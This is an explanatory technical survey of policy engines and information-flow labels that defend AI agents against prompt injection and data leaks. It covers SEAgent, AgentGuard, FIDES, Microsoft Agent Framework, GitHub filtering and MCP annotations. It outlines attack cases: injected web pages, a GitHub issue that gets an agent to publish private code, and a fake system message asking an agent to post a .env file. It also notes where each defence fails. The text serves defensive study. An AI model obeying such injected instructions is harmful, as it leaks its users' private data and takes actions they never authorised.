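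For risks that develop over several calls, a rule can include a TRACE line, which describes a sequence of calls. In the deployment example, agents with a trust level below 2 may send a confidential document only to the administrator. The rule matches a call that retrieves document 0, followed later by a call that emails anyone other than the administrator. In the guide's expected output, a first request to send the document to the administrator succeeds, and a second request to send it to alice@example.com ends in an error that names the rule.

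The notation avoids the confusion over SEAgent's asterisk. An author can specify that the second call comes immediately after the first, or that exactly one call, at least one call, or any number of calls (including none) can come between them. A TRACE still establishes only the order of calls. According to AgentGuard's guide, the language's `derived_from_tool` function currently checks whether the named tool ran earlier in the session, which is a much weaker condition than the name implies.

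Luo and colleagues list three kinds of inspection: written rules, review by a language model, and review by a person. A rule can deny a call, allow it, or send it to either reviewer. If no model is available to review the call, or the model fails, the call goes to a person.

The reviewing model is useful when a simple condition isn't enough to judge a call, but using it gives up the repeatability that made fixed labels attractive. Ji and colleagues criticise defences that depend on a second model because an injection can deceive that model too. Each rule specifies its own action, so an operator who wants guarantees can leave the reviewing model out.

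Like SEAgent, AgentGuard allows any call that no rule matches. A rule permitting emails to approved addresses therefore blocks nothing by itself, and a second rule must deny or refer emails to other addresses. When several rules match, the server combines their results. The guide warns against relying on the order of the rules and recommends conditions that cannot hold at the same time.

The system also depends on the operator knowing which data is sensitive. AgentGuard's *Core Concepts* explains that policies against leaks work only if somebody explicitly marks that data during installation.

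Luo and colleagues show that a company could install and manage this type of control, but they report no measurements of how well AgentGuard resists attacks or how much legitimate work it blocks. They compare its features with those of ten other systems and list protection for multi-agent systems as future work.

### The office in both systems

To use AgentGuard, the hypothetical firm could give the third-party travel agent a trust level of 1 and the coordinator 3. Rule A then becomes:

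```
RULE: office_rule_a
ON: tool_call.requested
CONDITION: principal.trust_level < 2
           AND (tool.sensitivity == "high" OR tool.has_tag("high_impact"))
POLICY: DENY
```

The tag keeps the two meanings of sensitivity apart. The firm sets the sensitivity of read_payroll to high because of what it returns, and tags change_access "high_impact" because of what it does. Rule B depends on the distinction:

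```
RULE: office_rule_b
TRACE: Source -> ...? -> Sink
CONDITION: Source.sensitivity == "high" AND Sink.name == "send_email"
POLICY: DENY
```

If the firm had labelled both tools "high", this rule would also stop the coordinator from sending email after any change to access rights, even though the tool that makes the change returns only a confirmation. If the firm replaced the last condition with `Sink.boundary == "external"`, the rule would cover search_web too. The coordinator could then no longer put a salary into a search query, but it also could not search the web at all after reading the payroll.

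Rule B's block lasts until the session ends, and the developer defines what a session is. The deployment example runs two requests in one session. If the firm starts a new session for each request but the model keeps its old conversation, the payroll is still in the context but the record of reading it is gone. This is the second mistake that SEAgent's reset is meant to prevent. With AgentGuard, the firm would have to prevent it itself.

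To use SEAgent, the firm would label the coordinator TRUSTED and the travel agent UNFILTERED. Following the published examples, read_payroll would be LOCAL, READ, HIGH and PERSONAL; search_web would be EXTERNAL, READ, LOW and UNFILTERED; send_email would be EXTERNAL, EXECUTE and MODERATE; and change_access would be LOCAL, WRITE and HIGH. The table compares Rules A and B in AgentGuard with SEAgent's four policies, on the assumption that SEAgent's asterisk also covers direct calls. The last two rows are new.

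| Situation | Rules A and B in AgentGuard | SEAgent's four policies |
|---|---|---|
| The travel agent calls read_payroll | denied | denied |
| The coordinator emails a payroll summary to the accountant | denied | denied |
| An injected web page makes the coordinator call change_access | allowed | denied |
| The travel agent asks the coordinator for wider access, and the coordinator calls change_access | allowed | denied |
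| The travel agent emails a hotel to book a room | allowed | denied |
| The coordinator finds a venue on the web and emails the details to a client | allowed | denied |

SEAgent's policies stop both attacks on change_access, but they also stop everything else in the table, including the job the firm installed the travel agent to do.

The firm could adjust either system. In AgentGuard, a third rule could send change_access to a person whenever an unfiltered result appears earlier in the session, which would handle the injected web page. The travel agent's request is harder to handle because the server records the coordinator as the principal and nothing in the call identifies the agent that prompted it.

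In SEAgent, the firm could change some denials to questions, or exempt the accountant's address by adding a condition on the recipient. It could also lower send_email to LOW, which would unblock the travel agent and the venue email while the second policy still protected the payroll. But an injected web page could then make the coordinator send any client any message the attacker chose, as long as nobody had opened personal data first.

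Changing the labels in any way doesn't help when one tool returns different kinds of result. If the coordinator uses read_payroll only to count the staff for the caterer, the number is harmless, but both systems deny the email because the tool is labelled HIGH and PERSONAL.

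## Labels that travel with the data

Like read_payroll, many tools return both harmless and sensitive results under one label. A tool that fetches files from GitHub may return a published manual or the source code of an unreleased product, and an email reader returns messages from colleagues and strangers in the same list. The engine blocks harmless work if the label is strict and misses leaks if it is lenient.

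The risk of a tool call also depends on what the agent has already read. Posting a comment on a public web page is routine if the agent has read only public pages, but it could be a serious leak if the agent has just opened a private file. The agent uses the same tool in both cases, so a fixed label on the tool can't distinguish them.

Information-flow control labels the data. Each result gets a label when a tool returns it, and a program outside the model applies that label to whatever the agent produces afterwards. SEAgent and AgentGuard also keep a record of earlier calls, but they treat each result according to the label of the tool that returned it. FIDES, a 2025 system from Microsoft, can give two results from the same tool different labels.

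### A pair of labels

In FIDES, every piece of data has an integrity label and a confidentiality label. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Confidentiality can be either public or secret, but Costa and colleagues also define a more precise version, in which the label is the set of people allowed to read the data. The reader set for public data contains everyone.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, FIDES calculates the label of the result with an operation called the join, written ⊔. Denning wrote the same operation as ⊕. It keeps the more restrictive value on each axis:

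(*i*₁, *S*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *S*₂) = (*i*, *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂),

where *i* is U if either *i*₁ or *i*₂ is U, and T otherwise.

A text based on two documents may reveal the contents of both, so its reader set is the intersection of theirs. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one report and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of the two.

Whether data is trusted is independent of who may read it. A stranger's web page is untrusted and public, while the payroll is trusted and has few permitted readers. A stranger's email to the user is untrusted but confidential.

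An integrity label can also be the set of people who could have written the data. The join of two labels is then their union, since anyone who could write to either source could have contributed to the result. The policies below use only T and U.

### How labels spread during a run

FIDES keeps one label for the whole conversation, the context label *c*. In the basic version, it works as follows:

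1. The system message and the user's request are trusted and public by default, so *c* starts at (T, everyone).
2. When a tool result with label *ℓ* joins the conversation, FIDES sets *c* := *c* ⊔ *ℓ*.
3. The model's next response gets the label *c*. FIDES does not try to work out which messages influenced it.
4. If the response requests a tool, the call and each of its arguments also get the label *c*. The policy engine checks them before the tool runs.
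5. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have written to storage gets that label too.

The last step covers text that an agent saves and later reads back. SEAgent loses track of where such text originally came from. In FIDES's formal model, a file becomes untrusted as soon as the agent copies a web page's text into it. A real installation must store that label somewhere, which is easy enough in the firm's own database but harder in an outside service that has no field for it.

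Tools can label a whole result or individual fields within it. For example, an email tool could mark a message's timestamp as trusted, because the mail server generated it, and the body as untrusted. The basic version loses this precision once the message enters the conversation, because the context label combines the labels of everything in it. FIDES can also hide restricted fields from the main model so they don't change the context label.

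Costa and colleagues claim a guarantee called explicit secrecy for this procedure. Take the tool calls that the agent made, and let *g* be their combined effect on stored data. If two initial states *d*₁ and *d*₂ contain the same public data, they must still contain the same public data after those calls:

if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂),

where =ₗ means "has the same public data as". An agent that satisfies this condition can't copy a secret into a public place. However, the definition holds *g* fixed, so it ignores what an outsider could learn from which calls the agent chose to make. If an agent reads a confidential budget and then cancels a public event, the cancellation reveals something about the budget even if no text from it leaves the firm.

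This is Denning's implicit flow in a new setting. Non-interference, a stronger property, would rule out such flows, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive. To enforce it, a system would essentially have to block every tool that may write public data once the agent has called a tool that may read secret data. Rule B already blocks send_email in this way.

### The context label as a low-water mark

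The integrity half of the context label in FIDES follows Biba's low-water-mark rule, although Costa and colleagues cite Denning for their lattice and don't mention Biba. In both systems, one untrusted item makes everything afterwards untrusted. Biba ranks trusted data at the top, so a subject's mark falls when it reads untrusted data. FIDES reverses the order because its lattice shows where information may flow, and trusted text may flow into an untrusted document but untrusted text may not flow into a trusted one. Its join therefore moves the label up when untrusted data enters the context.

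Neither half of the context label reverts automatically. Microsoft's documentation for its own version lists this as a limitation for untrusted data, though a developer can explicitly drop an untrusted item.

Unlike Biba, which gives each subject its own initial level, FIDES starts every agent at T regardless of who wrote it, because it treats the agent's configuration, including its model and system message, as trusted. That is reasonable for an assistant a company builds itself, but less so for the office's third-party travel agent.

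### Two policies, and a way to combine them

FIDES checks calls against two main policies. The first applies to consequential actions, such as transferring money or changing a password. The engine allows such a call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted:

integrity(*ℓ*(call) ⊔ *ℓ*(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓ*(*a*ₙ)) = T.

The second applies to tools that send data. If *R* is the set of people who will receive an argument *a*, the engine allows the call only if all of them may read it:

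*R* ⊆ readers(*a*).

For an email, *R* contains the recipients. For a group chat, it contains the members.

Under the confidentiality policy, an attacker can still use prompt injection to make the agent send a message, but only to people who already had permission to see its contents. The integrity policy alone lets an agent with a trusted context send anything to anyone. Costa and colleagues accept this in some cases because no attacker has had a chance to influence the agent, so they assume that the user intended the disclosure. They describe this as a form of robust declassification, which means declassification that an attacker can't trigger.

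They tested two combinations of the policies. The permissive combination allows a call if either policy allows it, and the strict combination requires both to allow it.

| Context | May all recipients read the data? | Permissive (robust declassification) | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | yes | allow | allow |
| Trusted | no | allow | deny |
| Untrusted | yes | allow | deny |
| Untrusted | no | deny | deny |

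Costa and colleagues assigned a policy to each of 27 tools. Five tools, including those for email and chat messages, got the permissive combination. Another 21, including the tools for deleting files, sending money and booking hotels, got only the integrity test. Only the tool that adds participants to a calendar event got the strict combination. They also made the confidentiality test fail for any message that contained an untrusted link, because a link can carry data to whoever runs the site.

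The second row of the table is the weak point, because the model can still make a mistake when a trusted context rules out an attacker. If a user asks for a payroll summary for the accountant and the model picks the wrong address from the contacts list, the permissive policy lets the email go. The policy is based on the assumption that the user intended the email, which is wrong in this case, and a check would have helped.

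### A reply to Marco

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of a leak with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in his inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who asks about the sales but isn't authorised to see the numbers yet. An agent that has read both emails could easily answer Marco's question.

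The permitted readers of each email are its sender and its recipients. After the agent has read both, the context has the reader set

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

A reply to Marco has *R* = {Marco}, and Marco is not in {Alex}, so the engine stops the reply or asks Alex to approve it. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the email's reader set would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the engine would have allowed the reply without asking Alex.

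The same calculation also blocks a harmless reply thanking Priya for her own sales figures once the agent has opened Marco's email, because Priya isn't in {Alex} either. The reply would have been allowed if the agent had sent it before opening Marco's email. An agent that handles each email in a new context would avoid most of these refusals.

The outcome in this example also depends on the engine's policy. Under robust declassification, the engine blocks the reply to Marco only if the context is untrusted. If the company labels all internal email as trusted, Marco gets the numbers. To prevent such accidental leaks, the company would have to apply the confidentiality test even when the context is trusted.

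Inferred reader sets are also approximate. Costa and colleagues derive them from an email's sender and recipient addresses, and acknowledge that people may have shared the email more widely. In that case the set is too small, and the engine blocks a message that would have disclosed nothing new.

### A public issue that asks for private code

Microsoft's second example is an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants connected to GitHub. A GitHub repository holds a project's files, and users can post bug reports or requests on it, called issues. A stranger can open an issue on a public repository.

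In Microsoft's version, a malicious user called sofiagarcia opens an issue in a public repository. The issue asks for information from a private repository, contoso/core, to be added as a comment. An employee's agent with access to both repositories later handles the issue. It reads the private repository and posts the contents where anybody can see them.

With labels, the run looks like this:

| Step | Label of the result | Context label afterwards |
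|---|---|---|
| The employee asks the agent to handle the issue | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The agent reads the issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| The agent reads contoso/core | trusted, private | untrusted, private |
| The agent requests a public comment | none, because the engine denies the call | untrusted, private |

The engine intervenes only when the agent has read both untrusted and private data and then tries to publish something. It doesn't need to detect that the issue is an attack, and it lets the agent open the private repository, which is an ordinary thing for an employee's assistant to do.

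Each part of this combination is fine by itself. An agent that works only on public repositories can post comments freely, since its context never becomes private. If the employee asks for a public announcement based on contoso/core and the agent reads nothing else, the context is private but trusted, so robust declassification allows the announcement. A fixed label on the comment tool could not distinguish these cases from the attack.

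The protection covers only the channels that somebody has identified. A chat window that displays images or links from any website can also leak data, because their addresses can contain stolen text. Microsoft suggests treating links to hosts outside an approved list as public channels.

### Microsoft Agent Framework

Several products now include simplified versions of this scheme. One is Microsoft Agent Framework, a software library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that the library's core Python package includes FIDES as an experimental feature from version 1.3.0.

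Integrity is trusted or untrusted, as in the original. Confidentiality has three levels, from `public` through `private` to `user_identity`, which is for credentials and personal data. Microsoft's documentation describes three settings that developers attach to individual tools:

| Setting | Where it belongs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `source_integrity` | tools that bring in data | sets the integrity of results that have no label of their own |
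| `accepts_untrusted: False` | tools with consequential effects | refuses the call if the context is untrusted |
| `max_allowed_confidentiality` | sinks | refuses the call if the context is above the stated level |

A tool can also label each item it returns, and these labels take priority over `source_integrity`. If a tool provides neither, its result inherits the combined label of its inputs. Microsoft recommends `source_integrity` for tools that fetch data and advises against it for tools that transform data. The setting replaces the inherited label, so a translation tool marked "trusted" would label its translation of an attacker's text as trusted.

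The other two settings correspond to FIDES's two policies, but the framework checks them separately. A private context can't reach a sink limited to `public` even if everything in the context is trusted. The built-in settings therefore don't provide robust declassification. Developers can instead have the framework ask a person to approve a refused call.

Three levels are also much less expressive than reader sets. Priya's and Marco's emails would both be `private`. If send_email has a limit of `private`, Marco gets the sales figures, and if the limit is `public`, the agent can't answer either of them.

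Microsoft demonstrates the settings on an agent that sorts GitHub issues. An attacker ends a bug report with a fake system message with instructions to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and post its contents as a comment. The agent can read the file, but the framework blocks the comment because the file is private and the comment tool is limited to `public` data. If the attacker had told the agent to overwrite a file instead, `accepts_untrusted: False` on the file-writing tool would have blocked the write.

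According to the announcement, the comment tool is blocked while any untrusted content is in the context. The example code doesn't do this, because it sets a confidentiality limit on the tool but no integrity setting. An attacker could still make the agent post a false or abusive public comment, as long as the comment contained nothing private. To prevent this, a developer has to add `accepts_untrusted: False`, and the agent then needs approval to comment on any issue it has read.

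The feature was still changing in November 2026. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists several changes to it in Python version 1.26.0, dated 13 November. One adds an optional function, also experimental, that lets an application classify messages from its own context providers. For conversations that users pause and resume, the framework now ties its label state to the stored conversation and rejects a continuation if the history has changed or is partly missing. Without such a check, untrusted text could return to the context without its label, much as in AgentGuard when a new session inherits an old conversation. According to Microsoft's documentation, the feature is Python-only and a .NET version is coming.

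### Labels and policies inside MCP messages

Agent Framework applies labels within one program. Many agents get their tools from separate servers through MCP, so the labels have to travel over the connection. Microsoft's prototype puts the labels in `_meta`, a general-purpose field in MCP messages, both in requests to call a tool and in the results. Software that does not recognise the labels can ignore them.

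Each label includes a path to the part of the message it covers. In Microsoft's example, an agent sends a request to post a note about an upcoming product announcement to a Teams channel. The request as a whole is untrusted and public, but the text of the note is trusted and has two permitted readers. Parts without a label inherit one from the parts around or inside them.

Servers can also attach a policy to each tool they list. Microsoft's prototype writes these in Rego, an existing language for access rules. The policy for the Teams tool works as follows:

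1. If the context is trusted, allow the call.
2. Otherwise, get the list of channel members from the server. If all of them may read the text, allow the call.
3. If some may not, ask the user, and list who would see the text for the first time.

This is robust declassification again, except that the engine asks a question instead of refusing. In the example the context is untrusted, so the note goes out automatically only if the channel has no members besides the note's two permitted readers. The engine reaches the policy's final "deny" branch only if it can't determine which members lack permission, for instance because the member list is unavailable.

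Getting the member list at the time of the call has an advantage over a fixed label, because a new member can make a previously safe channel unsafe. But the decision then depends on the server's response at that moment, so an auditor who wants to reproduce it later needs a copy of that response as well as the labels.

These labels are not part of the MCP standard. Microsoft says it will work with the MCP community on a proposal, and it has released a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't supply them.

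### GitHub's server and Copilot CLI

GitHub's MCP server can already label its results in this way. Users turn the labels on by adding the header `X-MCP-Features: ifc_labels` to the server's configuration. The labels come from a small package called `ifc`, which defines them but enforces nothing. The Go language's documentation site dates version 1.0.5 to 18 May 2026 in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), and its entry for a later release on pkg.go.dev shows that version 1.3.0 added labels for many more kinds of result. Some of the current labels are:

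| Result | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Files in a public repository | untrusted | public |
| Files in a private repository | trusted | private |
| Issues | untrusted | same as the repository |
| Logs from automated jobs | untrusted | same as the repository |
| Releases | trusted | same as the repository, but private if any is a draft |
| Members of an organisation's teams | trusted | private |
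| Security alerts | untrusted | private |

The table shows how much a labeller has to know about the service. Files in a public repository are untrusted because outsiders can get text into them by proposing changes. A security alert may quote an attacker's code, and it stays private even on a public repository because GitHub restricts who can read it.

Each result gets a single label. If a search returns nine public issues and one private one, the whole result is labeled private. The package's documentation explains that the items share one block of text in the agent's context, where the model can copy any of them anywhere, so a separate "public" label on one item would be misleading. "Private" stands for a set of readers, and the client is supposed to look up who they are when the agent tries to send something.

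Microsoft describes both files and issues from private repositories as trusted, but the package marks all issues as untrusted. The package is probably the better guide, since it contains the labelling functions. The difference matters when an agent turns a private issue into a public announcement. Robust declassification allows the post without asking anyone if the issue is trusted, but the engine intervenes if it is untrusted.

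On the client side, GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for labels behind a setting called `FIDES_IFC`. It updates a context label after each tool result, attaches the label to every call and shows a dialog when a call violates a policy. Microsoft says the feature enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's server and does not yet support other servers. An agent that reads a private repository through GitHub's server and posts the contents through a different one would get no protection from this feature.

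### Filtering before the agent reads

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents as automated jobs on a repository, takes a different approach. It removes untrusted content before the agent sees it. The maintainer sets a minimum level in the workflow's configuration:

```
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: "myorg/*"
    min-integrity: approved
```

GitHub's documentation defines five levels, from highest to lowest:

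| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | merged pull requests (accepted proposals for changes) and commits on the main branch |
| `approved` | content from owners, members and collaborators; everything in private repositories; certain trusted bots |
| `unapproved` | content from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| `none` | content from people with no previous connection to the project |
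| `blocked` | content from users on a block list |

With `min-integrity: approved`, the agent sees only the top two levels. This is the default for public repositories, while private ones have no filter unless the maintainer sets one. A gateway between the agent and GitHub applies the filter and logs each item it removes. Nothing tells the agent that items are missing, so if someone asks it how many issues are open, it may give too low a number.

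Maintainers can override the level of an individual item. A label such as "human-reviewed" can raise a stranger's issue to `approved`, and a different label can lower an item to `none`. If an issue has both, the lower level applies. An optional feature lets maintainers do the same with emoji reactions. Raising an item's level this way is endorsement. It replaces the filter's default, which is based only on the author's status, with a person's judgment. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* warns that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything they post from it counts as approved.

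Filtering applies the read condition of Biba's strict integrity. The agent keeps its powerful tools but never sees a stranger's issue. This suits an agent that edits code and doesn't need to read strangers' comments. It works much less well for an agent that sorts incoming bug reports, because strangers write many of them.

Under the general rules GitHub Next gives for the filter, every agent *s* and every object *o* has a set of secrecy tags and a set of integrity tags.

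- *s* may read *o* only if secrecy(*o*) ⊆ secrecy(*s*) and integrity(*o*) ⊇ integrity(*s*).
- *s* may write *o* only if secrecy(*o*) ⊇ secrecy(*s*) and integrity(*o*) ⊆ integrity(*s*).

The secrecy conditions are those of Bell-LaPadula and the integrity conditions are those of Biba, except that both use sets instead of levels. The agent here has its own labels, unlike agents in FIDES.

However, GitHub's system tracks secrecy labels but does not yet use them to block anything. In the attack on contoso/core, the default filter would remove sofiagarcia's issue if she had no connection to the project, so the agent would never see her request. But suppose she had contributed a small fix the year before, and the maintainers had set the minimum to `unapproved` so that their agent could sort contributors' reports. The issue would then reach the agent, and no label would stop it from publishing the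 private code. Any protection would have to come from the system's other controls, such as its network firewall and its limits on what an agent can output.

### The office with labelled data

The hypothetical firm can now rewrite Rule B with reader sets. It decides that the owner, the bookkeeper and the outside accountant may read the payroll. It also adds a rule for integrity. As before, *c*(*s*) is the context label of agent *s*.

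Rule B, with readers: deny the call (*s*, *t*) if *t* sends data to recipients *R* and *R* ⊄ readers(*c*(*s*)).

Rule C: deny the call (*s*, *t*) if *t* has a high impact level and integrity(*c*(*s*)) = U.

The table leaves out Rule A to show what data labels can do without it. The original Rule B has only two sensitivity levels, low and high.

| Situation | Original Rule B | Rule B with readers, and Rule C |
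|---|---|---|
| The travel agent calls read_payroll | allowed | allowed |
| The coordinator emails a payroll summary to the accountant | denied | allowed |
| An injected web page makes the coordinator call change_access | allowed | denied |
| The travel agent, before reading anything, asks the coordinator for wider access, and the coordinator calls change_access | allowed | allowed |
| The travel agent emails a hotel to book a room | allowed | allowed |
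| The coordinator finds a venue on the web and emails the details to a client | allowed | allowed |
| The coordinator reads the payroll and emails a headcount to the caterer | denied | denied |

Reader sets allow the coordinator to send the summary to the accountant. After reading the payroll, the coordinator has the reader set {owner, bookkeeper, accountant}, which includes the accountant, the summary's only recipient. The summary would be allowed even if the coordinator had read an untrusted web page first, since an injection could at most send the payroll to somebody who may already read it. The firm can also close the gap in search_web by treating it as a tool that sends data to everyone.

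The hotel booking and the venue email, which SEAgent's four policies blocked, succeed here because neither agent has read anything confidential. However, as with a LOW rating for send_email in SEAgent, an attacker could use an injected web page to control the message to the client. If the firm adopted Costa and colleagues' ban on untrusted links, a venue email containing the venue's web address would fail.

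The caterer still doesn't get the headcount. The firm could change read_payroll so that a request for it returns only that number, with a public label. The count comes from confidential records, so this is a declassification, and somebody at the firm has to decide that releasing the count is harmless. Robust declassification would also let the email through, because the payroll is trusted, but it would let the coordinator email the caterer the entire payroll by mistake.

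Both remaining failures involve the travel agent. When it calls read_payroll, its context is empty, so Rules B and C don't block the call. Rule B later prevents it from emailing the salaries to a hotel, but the payroll may already have left the firm. If the vendor hosts the model behind the travel agent, that happened when the tool's result reached the model. FIDES doesn't address this, because it assumes that the agent's own configuration is trustworthy.

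The request for wider access succeeds for a similar reason. The vendor can put the request in the travel agent's system message, as in the smart-lock attack on SEAgent's test system. FIDES labels system messages as trusted by default, so the request reaches the coordinator with a trusted label. If the travel agent had already searched for hotels, its context would be untrusted, its message to the coordinator would carry that label, and Rule C would deny change_access.

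Rule A stops the travel agent from calling either tool itself. To get the same effect from data labels, the firm has to give each agent two fixed values.

The first is an initial integrity level. If the travel agent's context starts at U instead of T, Rule C denies it change_access from its first call. Its messages are then also untrusted, so the coordinator can't change access rights on its behalf. This is stricter than Rule A, which allowed the indirect request, but the coordinator now loses change_access whenever it receives a booking report.

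The second is a clearance, which limits what the agent may read. The context label can't serve as one, because it adjusts to whatever the agent reads. Bell and LaPadula's 1976 model kept the two separate, as a current level and a clearance. GitHub Next's read rule has the same effect, since an agent must already hold an item's secrecy tag to read it. If the firm tagged the salary data "payroll" and gave that tag to the coordinator but not the travel agent, the travel agent's call to read_payroll would fail even with an empty context.

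## Labels that tool providers declare about their own tools

The hypothetical firm has four tools and could label them in an afternoon. An agent connected to a dozen outside services might have hundreds of tools, written by outside developers. Those developers know best what their tools do, and the Model Context Protocol has fields where they can declare this.

An MCP server offers tools to an MCP client, the part of an agent application that communicates with servers. When the client requests a list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, plain-language description, parameter definitions and any annotations the provider has supplied. The client has all of this before the model requests its first call. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits. Although the number of downloads is not the number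 of users, a field in MCP can clearly reach far more software than the labels in SEAgent or Agent Framework.

### Four hints and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had tool annotations since its 26 March 2025 revision. Besides a display title, there are four annotations, each either true or false. The definitions below come from MCP's *v2026_07_28*, a reference page for the official Python SDK. The examples of client behaviour come from *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post by the MCP maintainers.

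| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | What a client can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not modify its environment | false | skip the confirmation dialog if true |
| `destructiveHint` | the tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | true | show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | retry safely after a failure |
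| `openWorldHint` | the tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | true | check the output for untrusted content |

A web search tool is open-world and a memory tool is not. The destructive and idempotent hints are meaningful only for tools that aren't read-only.

If a provider declares nothing, the client should assume by default that the tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. But the client has to apply these defaults itself. In the Python SDK, a missing hint arrives as `None`, and the default appears only in a comment. Python treats `None` as false in a condition, so code that tests `destructiveHint` without checking for `None` would treat an unlabelled tool as harmless. The maintainers report that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

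Several products already use the read-only hint. *MCP Tool Annotations*, a post in which Dumbris also promotes his own product, MCPProxy, describes some of them. Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel and other tools one at a time. VS Code Copilot asks for confirmation unless a tool is marked read-only, and ChatGPT's developer mode displays each tool as "READ" or "WRITE". About 17 per cent of users of GitHub's server turn on a mode that offers only read-only tools.

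### What the provider knows, and what it doesn't

A provider can read its own code and knows the service behind the tool. An outsider would probably have got some of GitHub's labels wrong, such as the ones for security alerts.

A shared vocabulary also lets a client apply a policy to tools it has never seen. A rule such as "ask before any destructive call" covers a tool that the user installed a minute ago. SEAgent's rules are general too, but somebody has to label each new tool before the rules apply to it.

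The provider knows much less about where the tool will run. The maintainers point out that "external" could mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on the deployment. A tool that searches a company's wiki might be closed-world to the company and open-world to a contractor who installs the same server, but the provider has to pick one value for both.

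Many providers declare no annotations. Dumbris describes a circle in which server developers omit them because most clients ignore them, and client developers don't use them because most servers lack them. The maintainers also see a split between developers of autonomous agents, who find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, and large companies, which want more annotations than MCP has.

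### What use is a flag nobody can trust?

Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the original proposal. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client should do with a flag it could not trust. Hosmer answered that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title.

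The compromise was to call every annotation a hint, tell clients to distrust hints by default, and let each client decide how much to rely on them. The current specification keeps this position. In the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the 28 July 2026 release, annotations are optional and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The instruction in a Python kit comment, never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server, is closer to Hosmer's view.

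The result then depends on how a client decides which servers to trust. The maintainers say that a company could base policy on annotations from its own internal servers and treat those from a random server on the internet as information at best. In practice, they say, most clients trust a server because the user installed it. A user who installs a server because it looks useful is therefore vouching for all its labels, probably without knowing they exist.

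The defaults make Spahr-Summers's question more pressing. They already describe the worst case, so every annotation that departs from them is a reason to be less careful. A client that applies the defaults strictly can learn nothing from an untrusted server, because the server could only add reassurance. A client that ignores the defaults, however, can safely believe `destructiveHint: true` from any server, since a dishonest provider has little reason to claim that its tool is dangerous.

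### Hints and contracts

In their March post, the maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. If a proposed annotation is useful only when it is true, they treat it as a request for a contract and would put it in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime instead. A server can declare `readOnlyHint: true` and still delete the user's files. Anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox.

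This advice is sensible, but one of the existing hints doesn't easily meet it. When VS Code Copilot skips a confirmation because a tool is marked read-only, the hint is useful only if it is true. The maintainers partly concede this when they say that a client can't act on a read-only hint from an untrusted server. The distinction between hints and contracts seems to apply better to uses of a field than to the field itself. A client treats `readOnlyHint` as a hint when it displays a badge, and as a contract when it uses the field to decide whether a person sees the call before it runs.

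Policy engines are an in-between case. The maintainers suggest that an engine can use annotations as one input among several, in which case the annotations don't have to be perfectly reliable. Rules A and B use no other inputs for tools, so they treat every tool label as a contract.

In the post, the maintainers also ask what a client would do differently because of a new annotation. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, had said of an early draft of one proposal that he couldn't see how it would change a client's behaviour. If only one organisation will use a label, on both its server and its client, the maintainers recommend the `_meta` field, where Microsoft put its labels for FIDES. Off-the-shelf clients won't read such a label.

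### The lethal trifecta

The maintainers also ask whether an annotation helps a client to reason about combinations of tools. Their reason is an argument by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models. In June 2025 he gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally.

If an agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send data out, an attacker who controls one piece of that content can use it to make the agent steal private data. This attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the three properties.

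A label on a single tool can't reveal the danger of combining it with others. Whether a tool that searches the user's email is safe depends on what else the agent can call. Researchers demonstrated an attack that combined a malicious event description in Google Calendar, an MCP server for the calendar and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The code tool completed the attack, and it could just as well have been built into the agent application, in which case it might have no MCP annotations. According to the maintainers, MCP adds to the problem because users routinely mix tools from several servers, and the provider of each can't know about the others.

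A client could check for the trifecta in two ways. It could look at which tools are available, or at what the agent has actually done so far. The office's coordinator has read_payroll, search_web and send_email, so the check on available tools would flag it before it did any work, and would go on flagging it every day. The check on past actions is more useful:

deny (*s*, *t*) if *t* is an external sink, and *s* has read private data, and *s* has read untrusted content.

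This is looser than Rule B, which doesn't depend on untrusted content. It would let the coordinator email the payroll summary to the accountant, provided the coordinator hadn't looked at the web first. FIDES's robust declassification also allows that email.

The trifecta covers only theft by an attacker, though, and the office has other problems. An injected web page can make the coordinator call change_access without using private data or sending an external message. Data can also leak without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use several MCP servers and faithfully do what the user asked. It argues that permissions to read in one place and write in another, each harmless by itself, can combine to carry credentials across a boundary. The trifecta rule would allow such a run if everything the agent read was trustworthy. Rule B would stop it if the credentials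 carry a high label and the destination counts as an external sink.

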